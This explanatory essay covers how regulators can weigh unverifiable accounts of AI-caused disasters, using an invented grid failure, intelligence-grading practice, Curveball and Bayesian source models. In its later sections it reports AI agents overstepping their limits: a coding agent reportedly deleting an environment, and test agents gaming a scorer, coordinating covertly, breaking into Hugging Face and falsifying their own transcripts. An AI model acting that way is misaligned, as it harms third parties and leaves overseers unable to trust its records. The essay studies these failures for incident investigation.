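# How institutions should decide when an AI catastrophe is known only from an unreliable account

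## The problem and a worked example

When people suspect that an AI system has caused a disaster, the institution that must respond has usually not seen it happen. It has an account, which is a statement of what happened and why, offered as evidence to people who were not there. The account may come from an engineer, the company that built the system, the system's records, or the system itself under questioning. Any of these can be a compromised source, meaning one that may be mistaken, biased, under pressure, tampered with or lying about the matter. An account is unverifiable if the institution cannot check it independently before it must decide. Checking it requires corroboration, which is supporting evidence that does not depend on the original source.

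The institution still has to decide, and waiting is one of its options. If it ignores a true account, the same system may do the same thing again somewhere else, possibly on a larger scale. If it believes a false one, it may switch off equipment that people depend on, ruin an innocent company and encourage other people with grudges to make accusations. Ignoring all unsupported reports would also do harm, because people notice things that automatic monitoring misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

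Deadlines for reporting an AI incident are short compared with the time an inquiry needs. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and fifteen days otherwise. By contrast, the 49-member expert panel that investigated the blackout of 28 April 2025 in continental Spain and Portugal published its final report on 20 March 2026, nearly eleven months later, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page kept by ENTSO-E, the association of European electricity transmission operators. The panel traced the blackout to many interacting faults in voltage control and generation. AI was not among them, but the case is a good guide to how long it takes to explain a grid failure even when nobody suspects the equipment of giving false information.

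### Four claims in one account

In December 2025 a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes a Financial Times story based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, with little human direction.) According to them, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. It said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that a second AI-related event alleged in the same story did not affect AWS.

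An account like this bundles together claims that need separate answers. In the general case there are four:

1. Harm occurred.
2. An AI system caused it.
3. The AI system meant it.
4. The danger continues.

Amazon acknowledged a "brief service interruption" but disputed its reported scale. It also disputed the cause, although the two explanations could both be true, since a badly set permission can allow an agent to take a destructive step. The reported accusations did not include intent. On whether the danger continued, the insiders cited a pattern of disruptions, while Amazon cited new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

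Each claim can be true without the next. A grid can fail with no AI involved. An agent can cut a power supply because it misread a sensor. An agent can knowingly defy its operators and then be switched off for good, so that it no longer poses a danger. The fourth claim can also be true without the third. An agent with a fault is dangerous wherever it runs with that fault, even if it intends nothing, so a regulator should not wait for proof of intent before looking at other sites.

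Here, "meant it" refers to misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against what its developers or users intend, as opposed to making a mistake. This definition does not depend on whether machines have minds. The difference between misalignment and a mistake matters because engineers can usually fix a mistake by removing whatever led to it, whereas a misaligned agent might work around the fix. Attribution is a judgement of what or who caused a harm and whether they intended it, so it covers both the second and third claims.

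Official definitions differ in which claims on this list they require. The AI Incident Database, a public register, collects events of "alleged harm or near harm", so an accusation is enough. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm to which an AI system directly or indirectly led, which means the first two claims. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers, among other things, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. That is close to the third claim without the first. Sidhu and colleagues, who compare these definitions, also describe a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository that records the entity responsible, the intention and the timing separately. An institution that hears a single dramatic story would benefit from separating its claims in the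 same way, because the whole story can never be more probable than its least probable part.

### Never, not yet, and refused

Evidence can be unavailable because it does not exist, because gathering it takes time, or because someone will not hand it over. The Iberian investigation encountered all three problems.

The panel could not establish why certain generating units had disconnected before the blackout because there were no usable fault recordings, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Better inspectors or stronger legal powers would not produce those recordings now.

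Other questions could be answered with more work, but that took time, as it can after AI incidents. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has acknowledged that a full independent investigation of misbehaving agents could take weeks or months, though narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner.

A month after the blackout, distribution companies and power generators in Spain were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality. The panel had a legal mandate to investigate, but ENTSO-E could only ask the responsible Spanish minister for the government's help, in a letter titled *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025). The grid operators in Portugal and France had passed on the necessary data promptly, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*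 (2026). By mid-July, ENTSO-E (2025) confirmed that every party had supplied data.

So a refusal can turn into an answer within weeks, or into a permanent gap if the records are deleted first. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that the AI company Anthropic stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for detected policy violations or where the law required it. Some approved customers had agreements that nothing would be stored. ENTSO-E sent its letter 30 days after the blackout, so if the missing evidence had been AI logs on the default schedule, they would have been due for deletion that day. The owners of the Spanish generating units told the panel that the recordings were lacking, but a company that would rather not produce a recording gives much the same reply as one that has none, which can make it hard for outsiders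 to tell the two cases apart.

### What is different about AI

Human saboteurs also doctor logbooks, and companies in every industry sit on embarrassing files. With AI, three difficulties tend to arrive together.

An AI agent suspected of causing a catastrophe may also have written the evidence about it. Investigators rely heavily on the agent's transcript, the stored record of its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers), its actions and the results it received. An agent with enough access can alter parts of that record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

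The company under suspicion often holds the best evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the traces an AI system leaves by how fast they vanish. The working memory of the chips may be overwritten within a single request. The full text given to the model usually disappears when the request ends unless someone logged it. The trained model and its training data last much longer and can be the best evidence of a cause such as poisoned training data, but they normally stay with the developer. The developer may also update or retire the model before the inquiry begins, so an outsider would be testing a different system from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version and configuration that produced it, which they list as a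 missing capability.

Unlike a saboteur who has been dismissed, the model may still be running in many other places. Ezell and colleagues separate system factors, such as training data, which stay the same wherever the agent is used, from contextual factors, such as the permissions it has at one site or a malicious web page it read. A system factor can produce a whole class of incidents, while a bad permission at one site may threaten no other site. How far the danger extends therefore depends on the cause, which the institution does not yet know.

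### Who gives the account, and who decides

The sources fall into three groups. The AI and its records are closest to the event but have the weakness just described. The company has the logs, the documentation and the staff who understand them, but it also has a lot to lose. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Insiders are present or former employees or contractors with access that outsiders lack, and those who report wrongdoing or danger are whistleblowers. Insiders may be the only people able to contradict the company, but they may also have a personal stake in being believed, such as a career, money or an old quarrel.

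Institutions vary widely in what they can demand. A company's board can order its own staff to preserve logs and can switch off its own systems. If the company bought the AI from a supplier, it can only request further access, unless its contract gives it a right to that access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate how access affects confidence with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients into a fraudulent product. The developer, which has the model and training data, concludes with high confidence that someone poisoned the training examples. The firm reaches medium confidence from its own logs. The regulator, which can only examine the model from outside after it has changed, reaches low confidence about the same event.

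European regulators now have stronger tools than that regulator. The European commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information and for access to models would become mandatory in August 2026, according to Agence Europe. Later that month the Commission made its first regulatory move under the Act by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an order concerning a general-purpose model, the broadly capable kind behind most chatbots and agents, can extend to source code, model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model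 off the market on a prima facie finding (one that looks sound at first sight) that the provider has broken the law. *Article 75c* of the amended Act adds fines for giving the EU's AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

These powers have gaps that matter for a power grid. The AI Office has exclusive authority over AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. That authority doesn't cover a supplier that built its agent on another company's model. The Act also requires high-risk systems, including safety components in electricity supply, to log events automatically, but for such uses the requirement now starts only on 2 December 2027. It will cover systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them, though those meant for public authorities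 have a separate deadline in 2030. An agent that a private grid operator installs today might therefore never have to keep the logs an investigator would want.

Even a regulator with full powers usually starts from what the company has told it. After OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages, OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not give its date, although the incident dated from the spring and the law requires reporting without undue delay. International bodies often have weaker powers than regulators. The Iberian panel, for example, needed a national ministry to get data from national companies.

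### The electricity example

The following case is invented. All the later sums use it, so its facts are fixed here.

- An electricity network fails for nine hours. Afterwards, technicians find its log server wiped.
- An engineer dismissed a month earlier says that the network's AI agent cut the supply, wiped the logs and still runs in three other networks.
- The agent's supplier denies this.
- The agent, when asked, answers that it did nothing.
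- Before anyone spoke, the regulator put 1% on the agent being the cause.

No one disputes that the power was off and the logs are gone, but everything else rests on the engineer's word. The main evidence of intent is the claim that the agent wiped the logs, since an agent that destroys the record of what it did looks guilty. But the Kiro story shows how an agent might delete things in a clumsy attempt at repair, and a wiped server does not show who or what wiped it. A dismissed engineer whose passwords still worked could have done it, as could an outside attacker or an employee hiding a mistake.

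To assess the claim of continuing danger, the regulator can ask the three other networks whether they use the agent and have an answer in an afternoon. It is harder to establish whether the agent endangers them, because that depends on why the first network failed. Some of the missing evidence may also be easier to recover than the rest. The wiped logs may be gone for good unless a copy exists elsewhere, but the regulator may be able to get the supplier's records with more time or an order that the supplier cannot refuse.

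The 1% is the regulator's prior, the probability it gave to the agent having caused the failure before it heard the account. Out of a hundred comparable failures, the regulator would have expected the agent to have caused one. The probability that the agent caused the failure intentionally cannot be higher than 1%.

How far the engineer's story should move that figure depends largely on its invention rate, the chance that an unreliable source would have given the same account whatever the truth. The regulator should then compare the resulting probability with each measure's action threshold, the probability above which the measure is worth taking. Asking the other three networks to copy their logs to a machine the agent cannot reach takes little effort, so 1% may already be enough to justify it. Disconnecting the agent from all three could put their supply at risk, so it would need a much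 higher probability.

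## Weighing one report from an unreliable source

Intelligence services judge reports from doubtful people every day, and many of them begin with the Admiralty code. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer who receives a report gives the source a letter and the information a number. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the US Army's labels:

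| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. The number depends on how well the content fits everything else the service knows. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for judging, which is different from knowing that the source lies, so neither is the lowest rating on its scale.

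Officers should grade the source's reliability (the letter) and the information's credibility (the number) separately. A usually honest informant may pass on a silly rumour, which makes B5, and a known liar may report something that three other people have already confirmed, which makes E1. Averaging the two grades would make both reports look middling, and a later analyst who never meets the source could not tell whether the doubt was about the source or the information.

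The engineer in the electricity example has never reported anything to the regulator before, so the letter is F. The number is probably 5, since the regulator's prior is only 1%.

Officers find it hard to grade the source and the information separately. In an army field exercise from the 1960s that Samet describes, matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 made up 87% of all ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%. If the number nearly always follows the letter, it adds very little information. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' answer about 15% of the time on the source and 49% on the information. A flow chart meant to guide them to the right grade did not help.

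Samet tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, they chose which of two camps an imagined enemy was more likely to attack. One report pointed to each camp, and one report had the better source grade while the other had the better information grade. The captains chose the camp with the better information grade 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When they put probabilities on graded reports, a drop of two levels in the source grade had about the same effect as a drop of one level in the information grade. Only ten of the 37 treated the grades as unrelated, and 24 said they could not truly judge the two independently.

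The captains mostly agreed on how to rank the grades, but not on what any of them meant. "Possibly true" meant a 40% chance to one captain and an 80% chance to another. That difference matters if a minister is going to act on the report. Samet suggested replacing the pair of grades with a single number for how likely the report is to be true, based on everything known, including the source's record.

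In two more recent experiments, 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and Britain and then 175 members of the public rated combinations of grades on scales from 0 to 100, without seeing any actual report. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but A5 information as more trustworthy. Their accuracy ratings best predicted whether they would use a report. The public answered in much the same way, so training in the code does not seem to change how people combine the grades. Earlier research had suggested that people contradict themselves more when the two grades conflict, but that result disappeared when the errors were scored differently, and it is still unclear whether they do.

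Samet also raised a problem with the best information grade, 1, which means that other sources have confirmed the report. A few sources might "confirm" each other by repeating the same highly improbable claim. Something close to this happened before the Iraq war.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who said Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed his information to the United States through the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. The CIA had no access to him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent out almost 100 reports based on what he said.

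US agencies had previously written that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they wrote, with "high confidence", that it had them. They attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources, but the three sources besides Curveball had supplied one report each. The CIA and a foreign service had already judged one of the three to be a fabricator. Nobody withdrew that source's report, so analysts used it again. Another of the three retracted the story a year later.

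Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, found no evidence of the factories. Two trailers that had looked like them were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Curveball had described a fatal accident at a production site in 1998, but travel records showed he was not in Iraq at the time. The CIA formally withdrew his reports in May 2004.

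Analysts had thought they had confirmation, partly because there were so many reports. A hundred reports from one man look like a lot of evidence in a database, but if he was lying, they were all worthless. The CIA also had satellite photographs of farm buildings where Curveball had said the trucks were hidden. A CIA analyst told a Senate committee that these counted as corroboration although there was no sign of the factories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*. The photographs supported the claim that he knew the places, but not the claim that anyone made weapons there. A sceptical CIA officer made much the same objection before the war.

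Doubts about Curveball's story were also lost as it was passed on. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* quotes the senior German officer on the case as saying they had always told the Americans that the story "was not proven". The October 2002 assessment described Curveball as a defector whom US agencies considered credible. The analysts apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but a reader without their training would have taken the description as a judgement of the man himself.

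Nobody had properly made that judgement. Officials in the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that handled the reports thought their role was to pass them on, and that the source was validated if the analysts believed the information. The analysts believed it largely because it was detailed and technically sound. The content was therefore used to validate the source, whose supposed reliability then supported the content. Grading the two separately is meant to prevent this circular reasoning. Hardly anything can count against a story once analysts treat missing or contrary evidence as a sign of clever hiding. When photographs showed a wall across the route that the source said the trailers took, analysts set the problem aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

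Even the inquiry into the failure may have repeated a confirmation that never happened. The Silberman-Robb Commission's 2005 report stated that US analysts had replicated the mobile laboratories. But the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg concluded, in work published by the Federation of American Scientists, that there was no replication and that apparently nobody had produced anything except drawings.

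### Belief in the claim and trust in the source

The Admiralty code offers no way to turn F5 into a probability, but the Bovens–Hartmann model does. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes the model as having two kinds of source: a reliable one, which always reports the truth, and an unreliable one, which answers without regard to the truth, as if by tossing a coin that may be weighted towards one answer. The recipient does not know which kind of source the report came from.

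The model needs three numbers: the prior (h), the chance that the source is reliable (r) and the invention rate (a). After the report, the probability that the claim is true is

h[r + (1 − r)a] / (h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a)

and the probability that the source is reliable is

hr / (hr + (1 − r)a).

Both formulas come from counting cases. In the electricity example, h is 1%. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer is reliable, so r is 50%, and that an unreliable engineer would accuse the agent half the time, so a is 50%. Now picture 10,000 failures like this one, each with a dismissed engineer.

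- The agent caused 100 of the failures. In 50 of these the engineer is reliable and accuses it. In the other 50 the engineer is unreliable and accuses it 25 times.
- The agent did not cause the other 9,900. The 4,950 reliable engineers do not accuse it, but 2,475 of the 4,950 unreliable ones do.

That makes 2,550 accusations, of which 75 are true. The probability that the agent caused the failure has risen from 1% to 2.9%. Only 50 of the accusations come from reliable engineers, so the probability that this engineer is reliable has fallen from 50% to 2%.

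A report can make a claim more probable while ruining the reputation of the person who made it. The reputation suffers because the regulator started out thinking the claim very unlikely, and most people who make very unlikely claims are wrong. The report is still some evidence for the claim because a reliable engineer would have made the accusation only if it were true.

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave people expected claims, such as that drinking a lot is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and unexpected ones, such as the same claim about valium. Participants rated sources as less reliable after an unexpected claim. They also gave less weight to claims from sources they thought unreliable.

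In the model, trust falls when a is larger than h and rises when h is larger than a. This helps to explain how Curveball could win so much trust. Suppose an agency already thinks there is a 70% chance that a country has a secret weapons programme. A defector says that it does, the agency thinks there is a 50% chance that the defector is reliable, and a is again 0.5. The agency's belief in the programme rises to 87.5%, and its trust in the defector rises to 58% simply because the defector agreed with it. A regulator who already suspected AI agents of causing blackouts could make the same mistake with the engineer, and one who thought the idea absurd would dismiss an honest engineer too quickly.

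### Hume's argument and the lottery reply

The philosopher David Hume thought that testimony to a sufficiently extraordinary event should almost never persuade anyone. In "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that they are usually right. If a witness reports something that all our other experience counts against, we have to weigh that experience against our experience of witnesses. Hume concluded that we should accept a miracle on testimony only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

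This is hard to fault as a rule about probability. In the 10,000 failures above, an accusation is false 2,475 times and true 75 times, so it would be much less surprising if the engineer's story were false than if it were true. Hume also thought that people love wonders and enjoy passing them on, which corresponds to a high invention rate in the model.

The rule still allows testimony to pass the test, though. Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, replied in 1767 that we accept very improbable reports all the time. Suppose a newspaper gets lottery results right nine times out of ten and reports which of a million tickets won. The prior for that number was one in a million, yet the reader is right to be about 90% sure of it. A careless printer could have printed any of the other numbers, so the chance of printing this one by mistake was also tiny, which cancels out the low prior.

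The same can happen in the electricity example. Suppose the engineer's report contains details that someone making up a story would be unlikely to think of, so that a is 0.01. The 10,000 failures then produce only 100 accusations like this one, of which 50.5 are true on average. Belief in the claim rises to 50.5%, and trust in the engineer stays at 50%.

A report is weaker evidence when the source had a motive to invent that particular claim. If the newspaper's editor owned the ticket, a dishonest editor would be very likely to print that number. With an invention rate of 0.9, the probability that the ticket really won falls from 90% to about one in 90,000. A dismissed engineer who blames the system they used to work on may also have had a motive to make that accusation. If a is 0.9, the report raises the probability that the agent did it to only 2.1%. Even if every unreliable engineer would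 have made the accusation, the probability would still reach 2.0%, because this engineer might be reliable.

Details should make a report more convincing only if an honest witness would probably give them and someone making up the story probably would not. An engineer who worked on the network can name substations, commands and passwords whether or not the story is true. Curveball's technical detail was much weaker evidence than it looked, because he was a chemical engineer, and the sceptical CIA officer wondered whether some of his knowledge came from published material.

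Details also make a story less probable, because there are more ways for it to be wrong. Suppose that the agent could have cut the supply in ten equally likely ways and the engineer names one. If the agent did cause the failure, a reliable engineer would name that particular way only one time in ten. If a is 0.01 for the exact story, the probability that the agent caused the failure is then only 10%. It reaches 50.5% only if a reliable engineer would almost certainly have mentioned those details.

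How far Hume's argument applies to AI depends on the prior. Unlike Hume's miracles, an AI agent cutting off a power supply would break no law of nature. Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost because nothing like it happened in his climate. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly and needed strong testimony, but the prince was still wrong. Regulators with little experience of AI agents in power grids are in a similar position. A clean record over a few years is some evidence that such failures are rare, but it is much weaker than the evidence for a law of nature. Even a prior of 1% is far higher than anyone would give to a miracle.

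### When a second report counts

Witnesses can also overcome a low prior by agreeing with each other. Charles Babbage argued in 1837 that enough witnesses could outweigh any improbability, provided that they are independent and each is more often right than wrong.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, define it precisely. Once we fix whether the thing a source reports on is true, nothing that the other sources say changes the chance of getting its report. Each source responds to the event and not to the other sources. If n equally reliable sources of this kind all report the same thing, the probability that it is true is

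h / (h + (1 − h)xⁿ)

where x is the chance of getting the report if the claim is false, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is true. In the electricity example with a at 0.5, a guilty agent draws an accusation 75% of the time and an innocent one 25% of the time, so x is one third. Each independent report therefore triples the odds. They start at 1 to 99 and go to 3 to 99, 9 to 99 and 27 to 99. One report gives 2.9%, two give 8.3% and three give 21%. A fifth would take the probability to 71%, even though the regulator would have put little trust in any of the five people alone.

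Suppose the second person is the engineer's friend, who heard the story from the engineer and believed it. *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), a guide to probability in forensic work, shows how to weigh a second piece of evidence. We take the first piece as given and compare how probable the second is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. The second piece adds only the ratio of those two probabilities. The friend would repeat the story whether or not the agent was guilty, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 2.9%. A newspaper article based on the friend's account would not raise it either, nor would a statement from a politician who had read the article.

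The same applies when one person tells the story many times. Ten statements by the engineer should count as one, unless the later ones include something new that the regulator can check, because somebody who has made up a story remembers what they said last time. If the regulator mistakenly treated the statements as ten separate tosses of a coin, the model would put the probability of the agent's guilt at 91%, since a coin rarely lands the same way ten times running.

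Sources can also be partly dependent, for example because they trained at the same place or rely on the same faulty instrument. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, use weapons intelligence to illustrate how badly things can go when an agency misses such dependence. They asked 100 people how likely a stock market crash was in the next six months, then told them, one at a time, that three economists had predicted one. The average estimate rose from 29% to 65%. Trust in the first economist fell after the first prediction and recovered as the others agreed.

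Participants then considered what they would think if all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same models. If the school had a bad reputation, belief fell to 32%, nearly back to where it started. If it had an excellent reputation, belief fell only to 55%. So people gave the economists' agreement less weight once they knew about the shared background, and they took the school's quality into account. The experiment covered only two scenarios, and Madsen and colleagues did not ask participants for an invention rate, so it tests the direction of the changes better than their size. It also told participants about the link directly, whereas readers of the intelligence on Iraq's mobile factories could not see how much of it came from one man.

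The engineer may not have seen the failure, because the network dismissed them a month before the regulator heard the story. They may have seen the agent behave strangely earlier and inferred the failure, or a former colleague may have told them about it. In the second case, the colleague is the real witness. If each of them has an independent 50% chance of being reliable, the chance that both are is 25%. If the regulator treats the pair as a single source and keeps a at 0.5, the probability that the agent did it falls from 2.9% to 1.7%. The regulator should find the colleague. If the colleague gives the same account, it replaces the engineer's report and does not count as a second one.

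Reports made after an accusation becomes public are less likely to be independent of it. An engineer at one of the other three networks who reports a similar fault before the accusation reaches the newspapers is probably responding to something they saw. An engineer who reports one afterwards may have read the story and now remember an ordinary glitch differently. Late reports still have some value, since people often come forward only once somebody else has. But a false accusation is more likely to draw matching reports once it is public, so the regulator should record when each witness first told anyone and what they had heard by then.

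### Choosing r and a

The sums are exact but the numbers that go into them are judgements. This is how the probability that the agent caused the failure changes with the regulator's choices, keeping the prior at 1%:

| Chance that the engineer is reliable (r) | a = 0.9 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 50.5% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 8.3% | 80.2% |

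Two careful officials could easily disagree about whether the engineer is 20% or 80% likely to be reliable. If they agree that the story was hard to invent, this disagreement matters a lot in deciding on a drastic measure such as disconnecting the agent everywhere. It hardly matters if they agree that the story was easy to invent, because the probability that the story is true is then below 10% on either estimate.

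The regulator's task would be easier if it could start with a rough guess for r and let the engineer's reports correct it. Merdes and colleagues tested this idea with computer simulations. A simulated listener heard ten reports from one source about whether a claim was true, and revised both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source after each report. The researchers tried sources of every quality and ran each combination 1,000 times. They compared a step-by-step version of the Bovens–Hartmann model with its main rival, the philosopher Erik Olsson's model, in which a listener can also come to treat a source as a liar whose reports count against the claim.

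When listeners began with no idea whether the claim was true, neither model made them much more accurate than a listener that kept its initial trust in the source. All of them did badly with a source that consistently said the opposite of the truth. A listener with nothing to check the reports against can notice only whether they agree with one another, as a consistent liar's reports do. Telling the listeners how often such claims were true helped them judge the source, at least in some conditions, but improved their accuracy about the claim itself comparatively little.

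Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of learning whom to trust when there is no record of past reports to check against outcomes. A record makes the problem much easier. Manufacturers of pregnancy tests can compare thousands of results with what happened later, but nobody can do that for an engineer who has made one accusation about one blackout. The regulator can still use the model for a single report, but it has to estimate r from other evidence, such as the engineer's past work, their access to the system, or whether their earlier warnings turned out to be right.

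The model also simplifies what it means to be unreliable. Real people do not answer by coin toss, as its unreliable sources do. Merdes and colleagues treat the coin toss as a stand-in for the listener's ignorance of how such a source arrives at its report. A reliable source in the model never makes a mistake, so an engineer who sincerely misread a log counts as unreliable, as does one who made the story up. The invention rate has to cover both. An honest engineer might blame the agent because everyone at the company already distrusted it, and in that case a would be high even without a grudge.

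For these reasons the regulator should report a range and say what it depends on. "Between 2% and 50%, depending on whether the engineer could have invented the details" is more useful to a minister than a rating of F5, and less misleading than the midpoint. Investigators can also use it to decide what to ask first. They should question the engineer, and anyone the engineer names, about details only a witness would know, before the findings from the damaged network become public and anyone can repeat them.

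## When the evidence is the AI's own records or words

In the electricity example, the regulator has so far weighed only the engineer's story. It could also read what is left of the agent's records or question the agent, but that evidence would come from the suspect. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best guide to how this works in practice, because outsiders examined more than a thousand transcripts from the tests that led to it and published what was wrong with them.

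### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI approved a new round of tests with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can break into a program through a particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from those 198.

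Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them began leaving notes for each other in a shared service they used to fetch software, and the notes grew into a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the main board, and Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials that the company's users had left exposed online, got into its internal systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

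When Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a model that anyone could download. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, while investigating a break-in on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack because Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its attacker stole them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this discovery from a talk by OpenAI.

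Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. This corroborated the evidence because the two companies had kept separate records, and the same stolen credentials were very unlikely to appear in both by coincidence. The companies used these records to establish who had done it, without asking a model anything.

The motive was harder to establish. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from recovered agent logs and its own records. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. This was a sensible inference from what they took, since the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests.

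Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' chains of thought, which pointed to a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they mostly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged the main motive to be the scorer for about 60% and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

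The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI was not checking transcripts in the way they assumed, so they could apparently have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their chains of thought may accurately record why they attacked Hugging Face, but would have misled anyone trying to learn how the test worked.

### What was wrong with the transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact what they published. The three investigators worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts.

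At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, contained falsified entries, so these records did not always match what the agent had done. All the false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI search that found the 96 missed some cases the investigators knew about from other work. At least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never a person. That is mildly reassuring about intent, but false entries mislead human readers just as well.

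Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, though they could not rule it out. They argued that crude tests are far from tampering that hides itself, and that they would have expected to see some attempts in between. This is a fair argument about agents that were developing their methods step by step and sharing each advance on a message board, but it would be much weaker for an agent that already knew how to hide its tampering.

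OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be right if they mean different logs. A regulator in this position should ask which log each party means, and who or what could write to it.

Most of the transcripts also had small gaps. Some stopped early, and resets of the agents' working environments had wiped short stretches of others. The investigators thought they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. When they tested this method on known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. In the electricity example, an error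 of that size could move the agent's last command from before the failure to after the power came back.

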